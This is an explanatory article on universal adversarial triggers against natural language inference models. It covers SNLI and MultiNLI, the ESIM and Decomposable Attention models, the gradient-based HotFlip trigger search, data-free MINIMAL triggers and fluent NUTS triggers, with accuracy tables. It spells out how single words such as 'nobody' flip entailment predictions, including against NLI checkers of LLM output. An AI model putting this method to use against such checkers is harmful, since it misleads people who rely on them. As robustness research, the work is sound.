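# Trigger words in natural language inference: how one added word flips predictions, why it works across models, and what dataset artefacts explain

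## What is natural language inference, and what counts as an attack on it?

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges the hypothesis on the assumption that the premise is true. It chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is true, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Researchers also call the task recognizing textual entailment, and since the early 2000s they have used it to test how well models handle the meaning of sentences. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) showed in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that adding one fixed word to the front of every hypothesis could reduce a model's accuracy on entailments from about 90% to below 1%. They called such words universal adversarial triggers.

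Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, wrote an example that covers all three labels. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypotheses are:

- "There are animals outdoors." (entailment)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." (neutral)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." (contradiction)

The entailment holds because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. The premise leaves open whether the dogs are puppies and whether there is a stick. The contradiction holds only if the pets on the couch are the same two dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific Ocean and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event; otherwise they are neutral. Bowman and colleagues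 therefore had both sentences describe the same photograph, which they say reduces the problem but doesn't fully solve it. They also let annotators use ordinary knowledge of the world. An NLI label therefore records what a sensible reader would conclude, and no formal rule determines what a sentence implies after someone has altered it.

NLI models are now used to check text written by large language models. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) treats a source document as the premise and a generated summary as the hypothesis, and tests only whether the source entails the summary. It scores each unfinished sentence while the language model is still producing it, so the system can avoid an error, such as a wrong first name for a former goalkeeper, before it enters the text. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) applies an NLI-based score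 to summaries of Indian court judgments, and *BiCon-Gate* (2026) uses entailment and contradiction scores to decide whether a fact-checking system should accept a reworded claim. A word that flipped such a checker's prediction from entailment to contradiction would make it flag an accurate summary as wrong, while the reverse flip would make it accept an invented claim.

### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

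Before 2015 the hand-labelled NLI datasets were small. The Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges supplied fewer than a thousand examples each, and SICK, released in 2014, had 4,500 training examples. Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs, to be large enough to train neural networks. The premises are photo captions from the existing Flickr30k collection. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw the captions but not the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one alternative that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false, so the three labels are almost equally common. The hypotheses are short, averaging 8.3 tokens (words and punctuation marks) against 14.1 for the premises, so one added word lengthens a typical hypothesis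 by about an eighth.

Each pair's initial label is the one its author intended. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets, Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to choose a label. Any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the one the dataset records as correct. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs. The majority overruled the author in 6.8%, and standard evaluations leave out the roughly 2% that had no majority. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. More than nine in ten training pairs never went through this check, so a model trained on SNLI learns mostly from labels that record only what the author intended.

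Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the method on more varied text. They objected that SNLI hardly touches on time, belief or possibility because captions describe concrete visual scenes. Their corpus, MultiNLI (often MNLI), has about 433,000 pairs and takes its premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Five of the genres occur only in the development and test sets, so accuracy can be measured separately on "matched" text, from genres in the training set, and "mismatched" text, from the other five. As with SNLI, a worker read each premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

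MultiNLI is much harder than SNLI. Williams and colleagues trained the same model on each dataset in turn, and it scored 86.7% on SNLI's test set but only about 72% on MultiNLI's. Careless labelling is unlikely to explain the gap, because individual annotators matched the gold label about equally often in both (89.0% and 88.7%). People wrote both datasets to order in the same way, which left patterns linking particular words to particular labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named these patterns annotation artefacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

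### The models

Most of the early evidence on triggers concerns two neural networks built for NLI. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, started from the idea that matching up small pieces of the two sentences is often enough to find the label. Their model represents every word as a vector, a list of numbers, and then works in three steps:

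1. *Attend.* The model scores each premise word against each hypothesis word: e_ij = F(a_i) · F(b_j), where a_i and b_j are the two word vectors and F is a small neural network. From these scores it computes, for every word, a weighted average of the words in the other sentence. In the running example "animals" should draw most of its weight from "dogs", and "outdoors" from "field".
2. *Compare.* A second network, G, takes each word together with its weighted average and produces a vector that represents how the two relate.
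3. *Aggregate.* The model adds up the comparison vectors of each sentence, and a final classifier turns the two sums into a score for each label.

The basic version does not use word order, but it still reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI with 382,000 parameters, a very small number even then. Parikh and colleagues list some characteristic mistakes, such as predicting entailment for "A band watches the fans play" when the premise has the band playing and the fans watching. The order-sensitive models in their comparison made the same mistake. One extra word in the hypothesis can affect the prediction because, whatever its position, it adds its own comparison vector to the sum and becomes another candidate for alignment with every word of the premise.

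The Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), which Chen and colleagues published in 2017, also aligns words across the two sentences, but it first runs a recurrent network over each sentence, so word order affects the result. Wallace and colleagues used both models with GloVe vectors, a ready-made table that gives each word one vector regardless of its neighbours. Parikh and colleagues kept these vectors fixed during training. Wallace and colleagues also tested a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo vectors, which change with the surrounding words.

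Transformer encoders such as BERT (2018) go further in that direction. Researchers first train them on large amounts of unlabelled text, then fine-tune them by continuing the training on labelled NLI pairs. The network processes the premise and hypothesis together, and its representation of each word depends on every other word in both sentences.

A large language model can do the task without any such training, from instructions in ordinary language. In a typical example, *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives the model a source document and one sentence from a summary, and defines the sentence as faithful if the source supports or trivially entails every claim in it. The model must answer 1 or 0, and 0 if in doubt. According to *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), early methods often treated factual consistency as a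 classification or entailment problem, but checks of individual claims have become increasingly common since large language models appeared. Researchers still use SNLI and MultiNLI to evaluate large language models, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) does. Prompting and fine-tuning can also overlap. Harary and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model to produce the token "1" for an entailed text and "0" for any other.

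### Attacks on one input and attacks on all of them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, while meaning to keep the correct answer the same. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with images. The change may be too small for a person to notice, and people still recognise the original object while the model assigns the class the attacker wanted. The attacker changes only the input, not the trained model or its training data. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, such as contradiction for a hypothesis whose gold label is entailment, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

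Attacks also differ in what the attacker can inspect. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. In work on triggers, the distinction is usually whether the attacker has access to the gradient, which describes how the model's error would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Wallace and colleagues used the gradients of ESIM and Decomposable Attention to find their words, then tried the words on the ELMo version, which they had not used in the search and call a black box. Under Vassilev and colleagues' stricter definitions, it is closer to a grey box, because all three models were trained on the same dataset, and an attacker who has data like the model's training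 data already knows something important about the model. An attack transfers when its trigger works on a model that was not used in the search.

Most attacks before 2019 were tailored to a single input. The attacker took one sentence or one image and looked for a change that would fool the model on it, then began again for the next. The universal alternative comes from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one small pattern of pixel changes, v, could alter a classifier's output on most natural images. Writing k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, they looked for a v that satisfies two conditions:

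- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, which keeps the pattern faint;
- P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, which requires the label to change on at least a chosen share of images.

Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does, then scales the pattern back if it exceeds a set limit on strength. Under one of the two limits they tried, patterns computed from 10,000 training images changed the labels of roughly 78% to 94% of 50,000 other images, depending on the network. A pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half the labels on each of five others.

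Wallace and colleagues brought the idea to language and made it targeted. An ordinary targeted attack looks for added words t such that f(t; x) = ỹ, where f is the model, x is one input and ỹ is the label the attacker wants. The universal version looks for the t that minimises the model's loss for the label ỹ *on average over all inputs* in a dataset. Finding t requires access to some model, but anyone who learns the trigger can then use it without that access. Wallace and colleagues also saw triggers as scientifically useful, because a word that works in front of almost any hypothesis points to a general pattern in what the model has learned, whereas a change tailored to one sentence may exploit a quirk of that sentence.

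An attacker can target the entailed hypothesis about the dogs by leaving the premise unchanged and changing the hypothesis to "nobody There are animals outdoors." The goal is to make the model predict contradiction. This pair is an illustration, but Wallace and colleagues found that across SNLI's entailment examples, "nobody" led the Decomposable Attention model to predict contradiction 99.43% of the time.

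Counting those predictions as errors assumes that the gold label is still entailment after the change. The corresponding assumption is easy to accept for images, because the added pattern is kept so faint that a person can hardly see any difference. But readers can plainly see the word "nobody", and its meaning bears on whether a sentence is true. One reader may skip it as a typing error, and another may take the whole hypothesis for a garbled denial. Wallace and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a review is positive or negative, by barring sentiment words from the triggers. This kept the search from returning a word like "amazing" for a negative review. Whether adding "nobody" to the front of an entailed hypothesis changes the correct label is open to dispute, and the near-zero accuracy figures measure a failure of the models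 only to the extent that it does not.

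## How much damage does one added word do?

Wallace and colleagues ran their SNLI attack separately for each gold label (entailment, neutral and contradiction). They used the development-set pairs with that label to search for single words that pushed ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA) towards a wrong label when placed before the hypothesis. The premises were left unchanged. They then put each of the top five words for each label in front of the test-set hypotheses with that label, and measured how often ESIM, DA and a version of DA with ELMo vectors (DA-ELMo), which was not used in the search, still answered correctly.

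The search did not use the test pairs either, so a word that merely suited the development set would have been less effective on the test set. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, later repeated the attack on ESIM with triggers of three to eight words and reported results on both sets. With the same trigger, accuracy on contradictions differed by less than one percentage point between the two.

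With no added word, ESIM, DA and DA-ELMo label 86.8%, 84.7% and 86.4% of the test set correctly. These scores were respectable for 2019, but Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists SemBERT, a model from the same year, at 91.9%. The attack tested designs from 2016 and 2017 that stronger models were already overtaking, so its results don't show how a current system would behave.

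The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the five words under each gold label, and the average change in percentage points over all five.

| Gold label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| | *average change* | −88.69 | −88.96 | −90.25 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
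| | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| | sleeping | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
| | *average change* | −80.85 | −63.66 | −64.07 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |
| | anticipating | 79.89 | 66.91 | 62.96 |
| | *average change* | −8.02 | −18.17 | −19.42 |

With "nobody" added to the front of the hypotheses, the models got almost every entailment pair wrong. The test set has 3,368 entailment pairs, according to *Natural Language Inference and the Dataset*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, so an accuracy of 0.03% means one correct pair. ESIM got one right, DA five and DA-ELMo seventeen, compared with about 3,000 each without the added word.

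In their abstract, Wallace and colleagues report that entailment accuracy fell from 89.94% to 0.55%, but they don't name the word or the model. Both numbers match the average of the three models for "championship". Adding "nobody" instead lowers that average slightly further, to 0.23%.

Accuracy on neutral pairs falls nearly as much on ESIM but less on the other two models. DA-ELMo still labels more than a quarter of them correctly after "sleeping" is added. Accuracy on contradictions falls far less, by about 8 to 19 points on average depending on the model. Even in the worst case, "joyously" on DA-ELMo, the model labels three in five contradictions correctly.

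Holding a model out did not protect it from the added words. Wallace and colleagues say that the held-out model's accuracy fell the most of the three. This is true for entailments and contradictions, but on neutral pairs ESIM's accuracy fell about 17 points more than the held-out model's.

### Where the predictions go

A fall in accuracy does not show which wrong label a model predicts. Wallace and colleagues also published the full distribution of predictions for DA, and the next table gives a selection in per cent.

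| Gold label | Added word | Predicts entailment | Predicts neutral | Predicts contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.46 | 8.58 | 1.96 |
| | never | 1.07 | 3.03 | 95.90 |
| | nobody | 0.15 | 0.42 | 99.43 |
| | championship | 0.06 | 98.40 | 1.54 |
| | sad | 0.50 | 94.19 | 5.31 |
| Neutral | none | 11.68 | 79.71 | 8.61 |
| | nobody | 0.01 | 8.45 | 91.54 |
| Contradiction | none | 5.10 | 10.10 | 84.80 |
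| | joyously | 0.03 | 29.04 | 70.93 |

(For the neutral pairs, Wallace and colleagues evidently swapped the entailment and neutral columns. The 79.71% and 8.45% that they print under entailment are their own accuracy figures for neutral pairs, and the rows above follow the accuracy figures.)

The label the model switches to depends on the added word. Adding "nobody" or "never" changes nearly all the entailments to contradiction. Adding "sad" or "championship" changes nearly all of them to neutral, as does adding "scared", at 94.30%. In the example of the dogs in the field, an attacker could use "nobody" to make the model reject "There are animals outdoors" as false, or "championship" to make it treat the sentence as unsupported. A summary checker that tests only whether the source entails the sentence would reject it either way, but the difference matters for a fact-checker that treats contradicted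 claims differently from unproven ones.

An added word can also raise accuracy if it pushes the model towards the correct label. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, re-ran the SNLI attack using Wallace and colleagues' code and tried some hand-picked words for comparison. Putting "because" before neutral hypotheses raised accuracy from 88.1% to 95.7%. "Spaghetti" raised accuracy on contradictions from 79.5% to 89.7%, but cut accuracy on entailments to 19.6%. These gains would be hard to explain if an extra word simply confused the model.

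Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a targeted attack has worked, because it doesn't show which wrong label the model predicted. Arockiaraj and colleagues list "mars" as the word that flips neutral pairs to entailment, since accuracy on neutral pairs dropped to 1.4%. But they also list it as the word that flips entailments to contradiction, and they give no breakdown of the predictions. "Mars" probably pushes both groups towards contradiction.

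Wallace and colleagues' breakdown supports that reading. They report that triggers largely failed to turn neutral or contradiction predictions into entailment. The added words can push DA towards contradiction or neutral, but all fifteen rows published for DA with an added word (five for each gold label) have fewer entailment predictions than the matching row without one. "Joyously", a typical example, raises the share of neutral predictions by 19 points when added to contradiction pairs. About 14 of those points come at the expense of correct predictions, and the other five at the expense of mistaken entailment predictions.

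### What the percentages measure

Each figure in the accuracy table covers only one gold class. The near-zero figures mean that the model gets almost no *entailments* right, but its overall accuracy can be much higher. If an attacker put "nobody" before every hypothesis in the test set, ESIM would misclassify nearly all the entailment and neutral pairs. If it still labelled every contradiction correctly, its overall accuracy would be about 33%, roughly what it would score by always answering "contradiction".

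An attacker who knew the gold label of every pair could do more harm by choosing the most damaging of the published words for each. Calculated from the class sizes and published accuracies, overall accuracy would fall from around 86% to about 24% for all three models. Most of the pairs still classified correctly would be contradictions. That accuracy is well above the 0.03% that ESIM scores on entailments alone, and the attack requires knowledge that an attacker in practice might not have.

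The averages also describe the best words that the search found, and an ordinary word does less damage. Wallace and colleagues report no comparison with arbitrary words on SNLI. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) tested randomly chosen words on ELECTRA-small, a small transformer, and entailment accuracy fell from 90.2% to 71.2%. At least on that model, then, part of the damage comes from putting any stray word in front of the hypothesis.

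Finding a very damaging word takes little effort. Arockiaraj and colleagues sampled words at random and kept the most damaging one, "sisters", which alone lowered entailment accuracy from 91.0% to 0.6%. Song and colleagues found something similar on ESIM. They drew 256 random sequences of three words, and the most damaging one lowered entailment accuracy to 0.36%. For contradictions, the best random sequence lowered accuracy only to 61.5%. Near-zero accuracy on entailments is therefore weak evidence that a search method is good, and contradictions are a better test because random sampling is less effective on them.

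The results are also hard to generalise beyond SNLI, because the test set comes from the same kind of captions and the same writing task as the training data. Wallace and colleagues attacked only models trained on SNLI, and left triggers that work across datasets to future research. Their results therefore don't show how much "nobody" would affect a model trained on MultiNLI, or a system that reads news articles or court judgments.

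### Repeats of the attack, and longer triggers

The result on entailments has held up well in later tests. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, compared the original attack with their own, which needs no real examples, and both produced the word "nobody". Adding it cut entailment accuracy from about 91% to 0.06% on ESIM and from about 90% to 0.18% on DA. Arockiaraj and colleagues also measured 0.06% for "nobody".

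The loss on contradictions varies more between studies. The top three words from the original method cut the accuracy of Singla and colleagues' copy of ESIM from 79% to between 64% and 66%, a loss of 13 to 15 points, whereas Wallace and colleagues found an average loss of 8 points. Wallace and colleagues' copy also started higher, at 86.31%. The size of the loss evidently depends on the trained copy as well as the model's design, but in both studies accuracy fell far less on contradictions than on entailments.

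With more than one word the gap narrows a great deal. Song and colleagues ran the original search for longer triggers against an ESIM that labelled 79.83% of contradictions correctly:

| Trigger length | Trigger | Accuracy on contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 words | humans possesses energies | 47.20 |
| 5 words | mammals tall beings interact near | 13.44 |
| 8 words | human humans initiate accomplishment energies near objects near | 23.02 |

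The eight-word trigger does less damage than the five-word one, presumably because the search does not always find the best sequence. Accuracy on entailments had already fallen to 0.00% with three words. The resistance of contradictions thus holds mainly for single-word triggers. But adding five words is a much larger change than adding one. It lengthens a typical SNLI hypothesis by more than half, and a reader would find the added words harder to ignore.

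Wallace and colleagues' attack on sentiment analysis needed more words for a smaller effect. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell to 46% with a single added word and to 13% with ten.

This doesn't show that NLI models are that much more fragile, because Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from their sentiment attack but describe no similar ban for NLI. The NLI search could therefore return "nobody" and "never". When Arockiaraj and colleagues ran the sentiment attack with sentiment words allowed, it returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", and accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91.0% to 8.6%.

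## How are the trigger words found?

Wallace and colleagues treat the choice of a trigger as an optimisation problem:

t* = arg min_t E_{x∼D} [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is one input, here a premise with its hypothesis, and D is the set of inputs that the attacker uses for the search. In an attack on entailments, D holds the SNLI development pairs whose gold label is entailment.
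- t is the trigger, and t; x is the same input with the trigger in front of the hypothesis.
- f(t; x) is the model's output, a probability for each of the three labels.
- ỹ is the label the attacker wants, such as contradiction.
- L is the loss, which is large when the model gives ỹ a low probability. For classification it is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of that probability.
- E_{x∼D} is the average over the inputs in D, and arg min_t picks the trigger for which that average is smallest.

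If a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.02 for the entailed hypothesis about the dogs, the loss is about 3.9. If adding "nobody" raises the probability to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01. The formula has no term for grammar or meaning, so a word that makes the hypothesis nonsensical still counts as a good trigger if the loss is low enough.

An attacker could find a one-word trigger by trying every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of, say, 30,000 words and about 3,300 development pairs per label, this would take roughly 100 million forward passes (runs of the model on one input), which is slow but feasible for a small model. For three-word triggers, there are 27 trillion possible sequences, so the attacker needs a shortcut.

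### The first-order estimate

The shortcut comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a news classifier by changing single characters. For example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report on the centenary of Soweto changed the predicted category from "World" to "Sci/Tech". To find the most damaging change, *HotFlip* ran the classifier once on the original text, computed the gradient, and used it to estimate the effect of every possible swap, instead of running the classifier again for each one.

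The same calculation works for whole words, but Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that swapping a word is much more likely to change the meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its label. They allowed swaps only between words with similar vectors and the same part of speech, and left very common function words alone. Under these rules, one or two swaps made a sentiment classifier mislabel only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Wallace and colleagues dropped these rules and averaged the estimate over many inputs.

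Let e be the vector (the embedding) of the current trigger word, e′ the vector of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss at the trigger's position, averaged over a batch of inputs. Treating the loss as a straight line near e gives

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · g

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The last term, (e′ − e) · g, is the replacement's score. A negative score means the replacement is predicted to lower the loss, which is what the attacker wants. Multiplying the whole embedding table by g once is enough to rank the vocabulary, and Wallace and colleagues note that this takes less computation than a forward pass in every model they attacked.

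In a toy example with two-dimensional vectors, suppose the current word is "the", with vector (0.1, 0.2), and the average gradient is (−2.0, 0.5).

| Candidate | Its vector | Minus the vector of "the" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | (1.2, −0.3) | (1.1, −0.5) | 1.1 × (−2.0) + (−0.5) × 0.5 = −2.45 |
| sleeping | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 × (−2.0) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.90 |
| person | (−0.5, 0.1) | (−0.6, −0.1) | (−0.6) × (−2.0) + (−0.1) × 0.5 = 1.15 |

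"Nobody" has the lowest score, so the search tries it first. By the same estimate "person" would make things worse for the attacker.

These scores can be wrong. Suppose the average loss with "the" is 2.0. The estimated loss with "nobody" is then 2.0 − 2.45 = −0.45, which is impossible because cross-entropy is never negative. The estimate uses the slope of the loss at "the", which is accurate only for small changes. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but even the nearest word is some distance from "the", and the loss may curve a good deal over that distance. The estimate is least reliable for distant words, yet if two candidates lie in the same direction from "the", the farther one gets the more extreme score.

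The search therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist words, then measures each one's real loss with forward passes. If the measured losses in the toy case were 0.6 for "nobody" and 0.3 for "sleeping", the search would keep "sleeping".

### The full search on SNLI

The whole procedure for a one-word trigger is as follows:

1. Put "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch of pairs that share a gold label.
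2. Run the model on the batch, compute the loss for the target label, and average the gradient at the position of the added word.
3. Score every word in the vocabulary with the first-order estimate.
4. Put each of the best-scoring candidates in turn in place of the current word, and measure the actual loss on the batch.
5. Keep the word with the lowest loss, take another batch and repeat from step 2 until the trigger settles.

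For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues tested 40 candidate words at each step. They averaged the gradients of ESIM and DA, so a word had to look promising for both models to score well. Averaging presumably makes sense because both models use GloVe vectors, so a given direction should mean roughly the same thing in each.

For longer triggers, the search fills the positions from left to right and can keep several partial sequences at once, a technique known as beam search. Wallace and colleagues used a beam size of 1 for SNLI, which keeps only the best sequence, and a single-word trigger has only one position to fill anyway. They found that a wider beam made little difference for classification but helped substantially in attacks on question-answering models. Testing more candidates mattered more, and it greatly improved the results in a trial with five-word triggers for sentiment analysis.

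The starting point of the search hardly matters. Wallace and colleagues also started from random words and from the word nearest the average of all the embeddings, and reached similar losses. They conclude that many effective triggers exist. However, the same few words recur. Verma and Agarwal ran the search on ESIM alone and list "nobody" and "no" for entailments, "cats" and "cat" for neutral pairs, and "joyously" and "celebrating" for contradictions.

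A simpler search takes a small step through the embedding space in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves to the nearest real word. Wallace and colleagues found that it converged more slowly, but on SNLI it can match the first-order search. In tests by Arockiaraj and colleagues, it found "nobody" for entailments. For neutral pairs it found "cat", which lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 0.5%, while the first-order search found "cats", which lowered it to 2.6%. The simpler search was much weaker on film reviews, where it left a model with 68.0% accuracy on positive reviews, compared with 8.6% for the first-order search. The quality of the search therefore appears to matter more for sentiment than for SNLI.

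All of this requires a fixed table of word vectors, which ELMo doesn't provide. When Wallace and colleagues attacked an ELMo-based sentiment model, they searched over characters instead and found strings that aren't words. Adding "u^{b" to the front of positive reviews lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%. Models that split words into pieces, such as the language model GPT-2, pose a smaller problem because replacing one piece can change how the text splits. The search therefore has to split the trigger again after each replacement.

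### Searching without any real examples

The original search uses more than 9,000 labelled development pairs. Singla and colleagues designed MINIMAL for an attacker who has a copy of a model but none of the data behind it. The method works in two stages.

The first stage generates artificial inputs, which Singla and colleagues call class impressions. It starts from a premise and a hypothesis that consist only of the word "the". It then replaces the words one at a time, using the same first-order estimate to choose each replacement, until the model assigns the pair to a chosen label with high confidence. To vary the inputs, the search uses different lengths and starting words and picks at random among the better candidates. The second stage runs the ordinary trigger search on these artificial inputs instead of the set D. For SNLI, 400 artificial inputs were enough.

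The artificial inputs don't look like captions. ESIM classifies one pair as entailment, though no reader would, when the premise begins "gecko robed abroad teetotalers blonds" and the hypothesis begins "civilization va physical supersonic". The results for sentiment analysis are easier to interpret, with words such as "captivating" for positive and "ill-conceived" for negative. Singla and colleagues' explanation is that a hypothesis on its own isn't typical of any NLI label in the way that "love" is typical of a good review.

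MINIMAL needs no data, but it needs gradients and access to the model's embedding layer, so an attacker could not run it directly on an online service that returns only scores. Singla and colleagues nevertheless use such a service, Google's language API, as their example of a model whose training data are secret.

The next table compares the top three triggers from each kind of search, with ESIM's accuracy in per cent after each word.

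| Gold label | Accuracy without trigger | Search on real pairs | Search on artificial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 91 | nobody 0.06, whatsoever 0.6, cats 0.69 | nobody 0.06, no 0.1, mars 0.1 |
| Neutral | 88 | shark 18, moon 17, spacecraft 12 | skydiving 14, orangutan 12, spacecraft 12 |
| Contradiction | 79 | expert 64, siblings 66, championship 65 | inanimate 67, final 66, championships 68 |

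The artificial pairs work about as well as the real ones. Singla and colleagues also generated hypotheses without premises. Searching these, they found "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats" for entailments, which lowered ESIM's accuracy to between 0.5% and 0.7%. For neutral pairs, they found "spacecraft" again, which lowered accuracy to 12%, and "drowning", which lowered it to 15%. They take this as further proof that SNLI models rely on biases in the hypotheses.

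Neutral pairs test a search method better than entailments, where even random sampling succeeds, and neither of the two searches in the table did especially well on them. The ESIM that Arockiaraj and colleagues attacked scores 90.96%, 88.07% and 79.53% on the three labels without a trigger. Song and colleagues report the same figures for a public copy of ESIM, and Singla and colleagues' figures fit them too, so all three groups probably attacked the same copy. Arockiaraj and colleagues' random sampling found "no", which cut accuracy on neutral pairs to 3.5%, while the best word in the table cut it to 12%. MINIMAL matches Singla and colleagues' own run of the original search, but that run missed better words.

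Singla and colleagues use arrows in their results that are meant to show which label changes into which, but the arrows are unreliable. In their main results, "nobody" appears under "Entailment→Neutral", but Wallace and colleagues found that it turns entailments into contradictions. The triggers for contradictions appear under "Contradiction→Entailment", although the 2019 triggers largely failed to produce entailment predictions. In these results, the label before the arrow is correct, since it matches the starting accuracy, but the label after it can't be trusted.

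In a second experiment the arrows have a different meaning. Singla and colleagues took words straight from the artificial inputs for one label and put them in front of real pairs with another. The row "Contradiction→Entailment" starts at 91%, which is ESIM's accuracy on *entailments*, so in this experiment the label after the arrow belongs to the pairs under attack. On that reading, the range of accuracies for the three words in each row is:

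| Words taken from artificial inputs for | Added to entailments (91% before) | Added to neutral pairs (88% before) | Added to contradictions (79% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 68–83% | 70–71% |
| Neutral | 0.1–0.9% | – | 65–69% |
| Contradiction | 2–9% | 9–21% | – |

Words from the contradiction inputs, such as "nap" and "olives", sharply reduce accuracy on entailment and neutral pairs, while words from the entailment inputs have a much smaller effect. This agrees with the 2019 results. Singla and colleagues' own text, however, describes the opposite pattern, in which entailment words cut accuracy on contradictions from 91% to below 10% and contradiction words cause no appreciable loss in any other class.

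The safe numbers are the accuracies before and after each word, provided that the reader identifies the gold label from the starting accuracy.

### Searching for triggers that read like English

Multi-word triggers are easy to notice. Song and colleagues point out that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur on average 14 times in the sentiment training data, compared with about 6,700 for words in ordinary inputs, so a simple frequency check would catch them. Their alternative, Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), searches only among phrases that a text generator can produce.

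The generator takes a list of random numbers, n, and turns it into a phrase. A small change to n usually gives a slightly different phrase, so the attacker can adjust n gradually, which isn't possible with words. At each step the method puts the current phrase in front of a batch of inputs, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to n, and updates n:

n_{k+1} = Π[ n_k + η ∇_n L(F(t; x), y) ]

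Here F is the classifier, t the phrase generated from n_k, y the correct label and η the step size. The plus sign means that the method raises the loss for the correct label, so the attack is untargeted. Π pulls n back if it moves more than a fixed distance from its starting point, because the generator produces poor English from unusual values. Song and colleagues ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points. They then ranked the resulting phrases by a weighted sum of the classifier's accuracy and the phrase's improbability under GPT-2, both of which should be low.

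On SNLI they attacked ESIM, which scored 89.76% on entailments, 86.52% on neutral pairs and 79.83% on contradictions without a trigger. The table gives ESIM's accuracy in per cent with each fluent trigger. For comparison, it also gives the accuracy with the most damaging of 256 randomly generated fluent phrases and with the trigger of the same length that the original search found.

| Gold label | Fluent trigger | NUTS | Best random phrase | Original search |
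|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | he was jailed | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| | a man stabbed his son | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Neutral | there is no | 2.52 | 11.59 | 0.06 |
| | there is no one or | 2.27 | 13.36 | 0.00 |
| Contradiction | he could leave | 54.56 | 58.02 | 47.20 |
| | he likes to inspire creativity | 40.07 | 55.51 | 13.44 |
| | they are helping for training achievement for a | 26.78 | 42.79 | 23.02 |

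On entailments, requiring triggers to be fluent barely weakens the attack, but random phrases chosen without the gradient work just as well. The gradient search helps on neutral pairs and on contradictions with longer triggers, where it lowers accuracy by 15 or 16 points more than the random phrases do.

The fluent phrases are more natural than the original triggers but don't pass for ordinary writing. When crowd workers compared one trigger of each kind, 78% of their judgements favoured the fluent one. When they saw a whole text, they called it natural 44% of the time if it began with a fluent trigger, 23% if it began with an original trigger, and 83% if it was unaltered. The workers rated only naturalness, not whether the gold label still held. A trigger such as "a man stabbed his son" could change the label, because it adds a claim that few captions would support.

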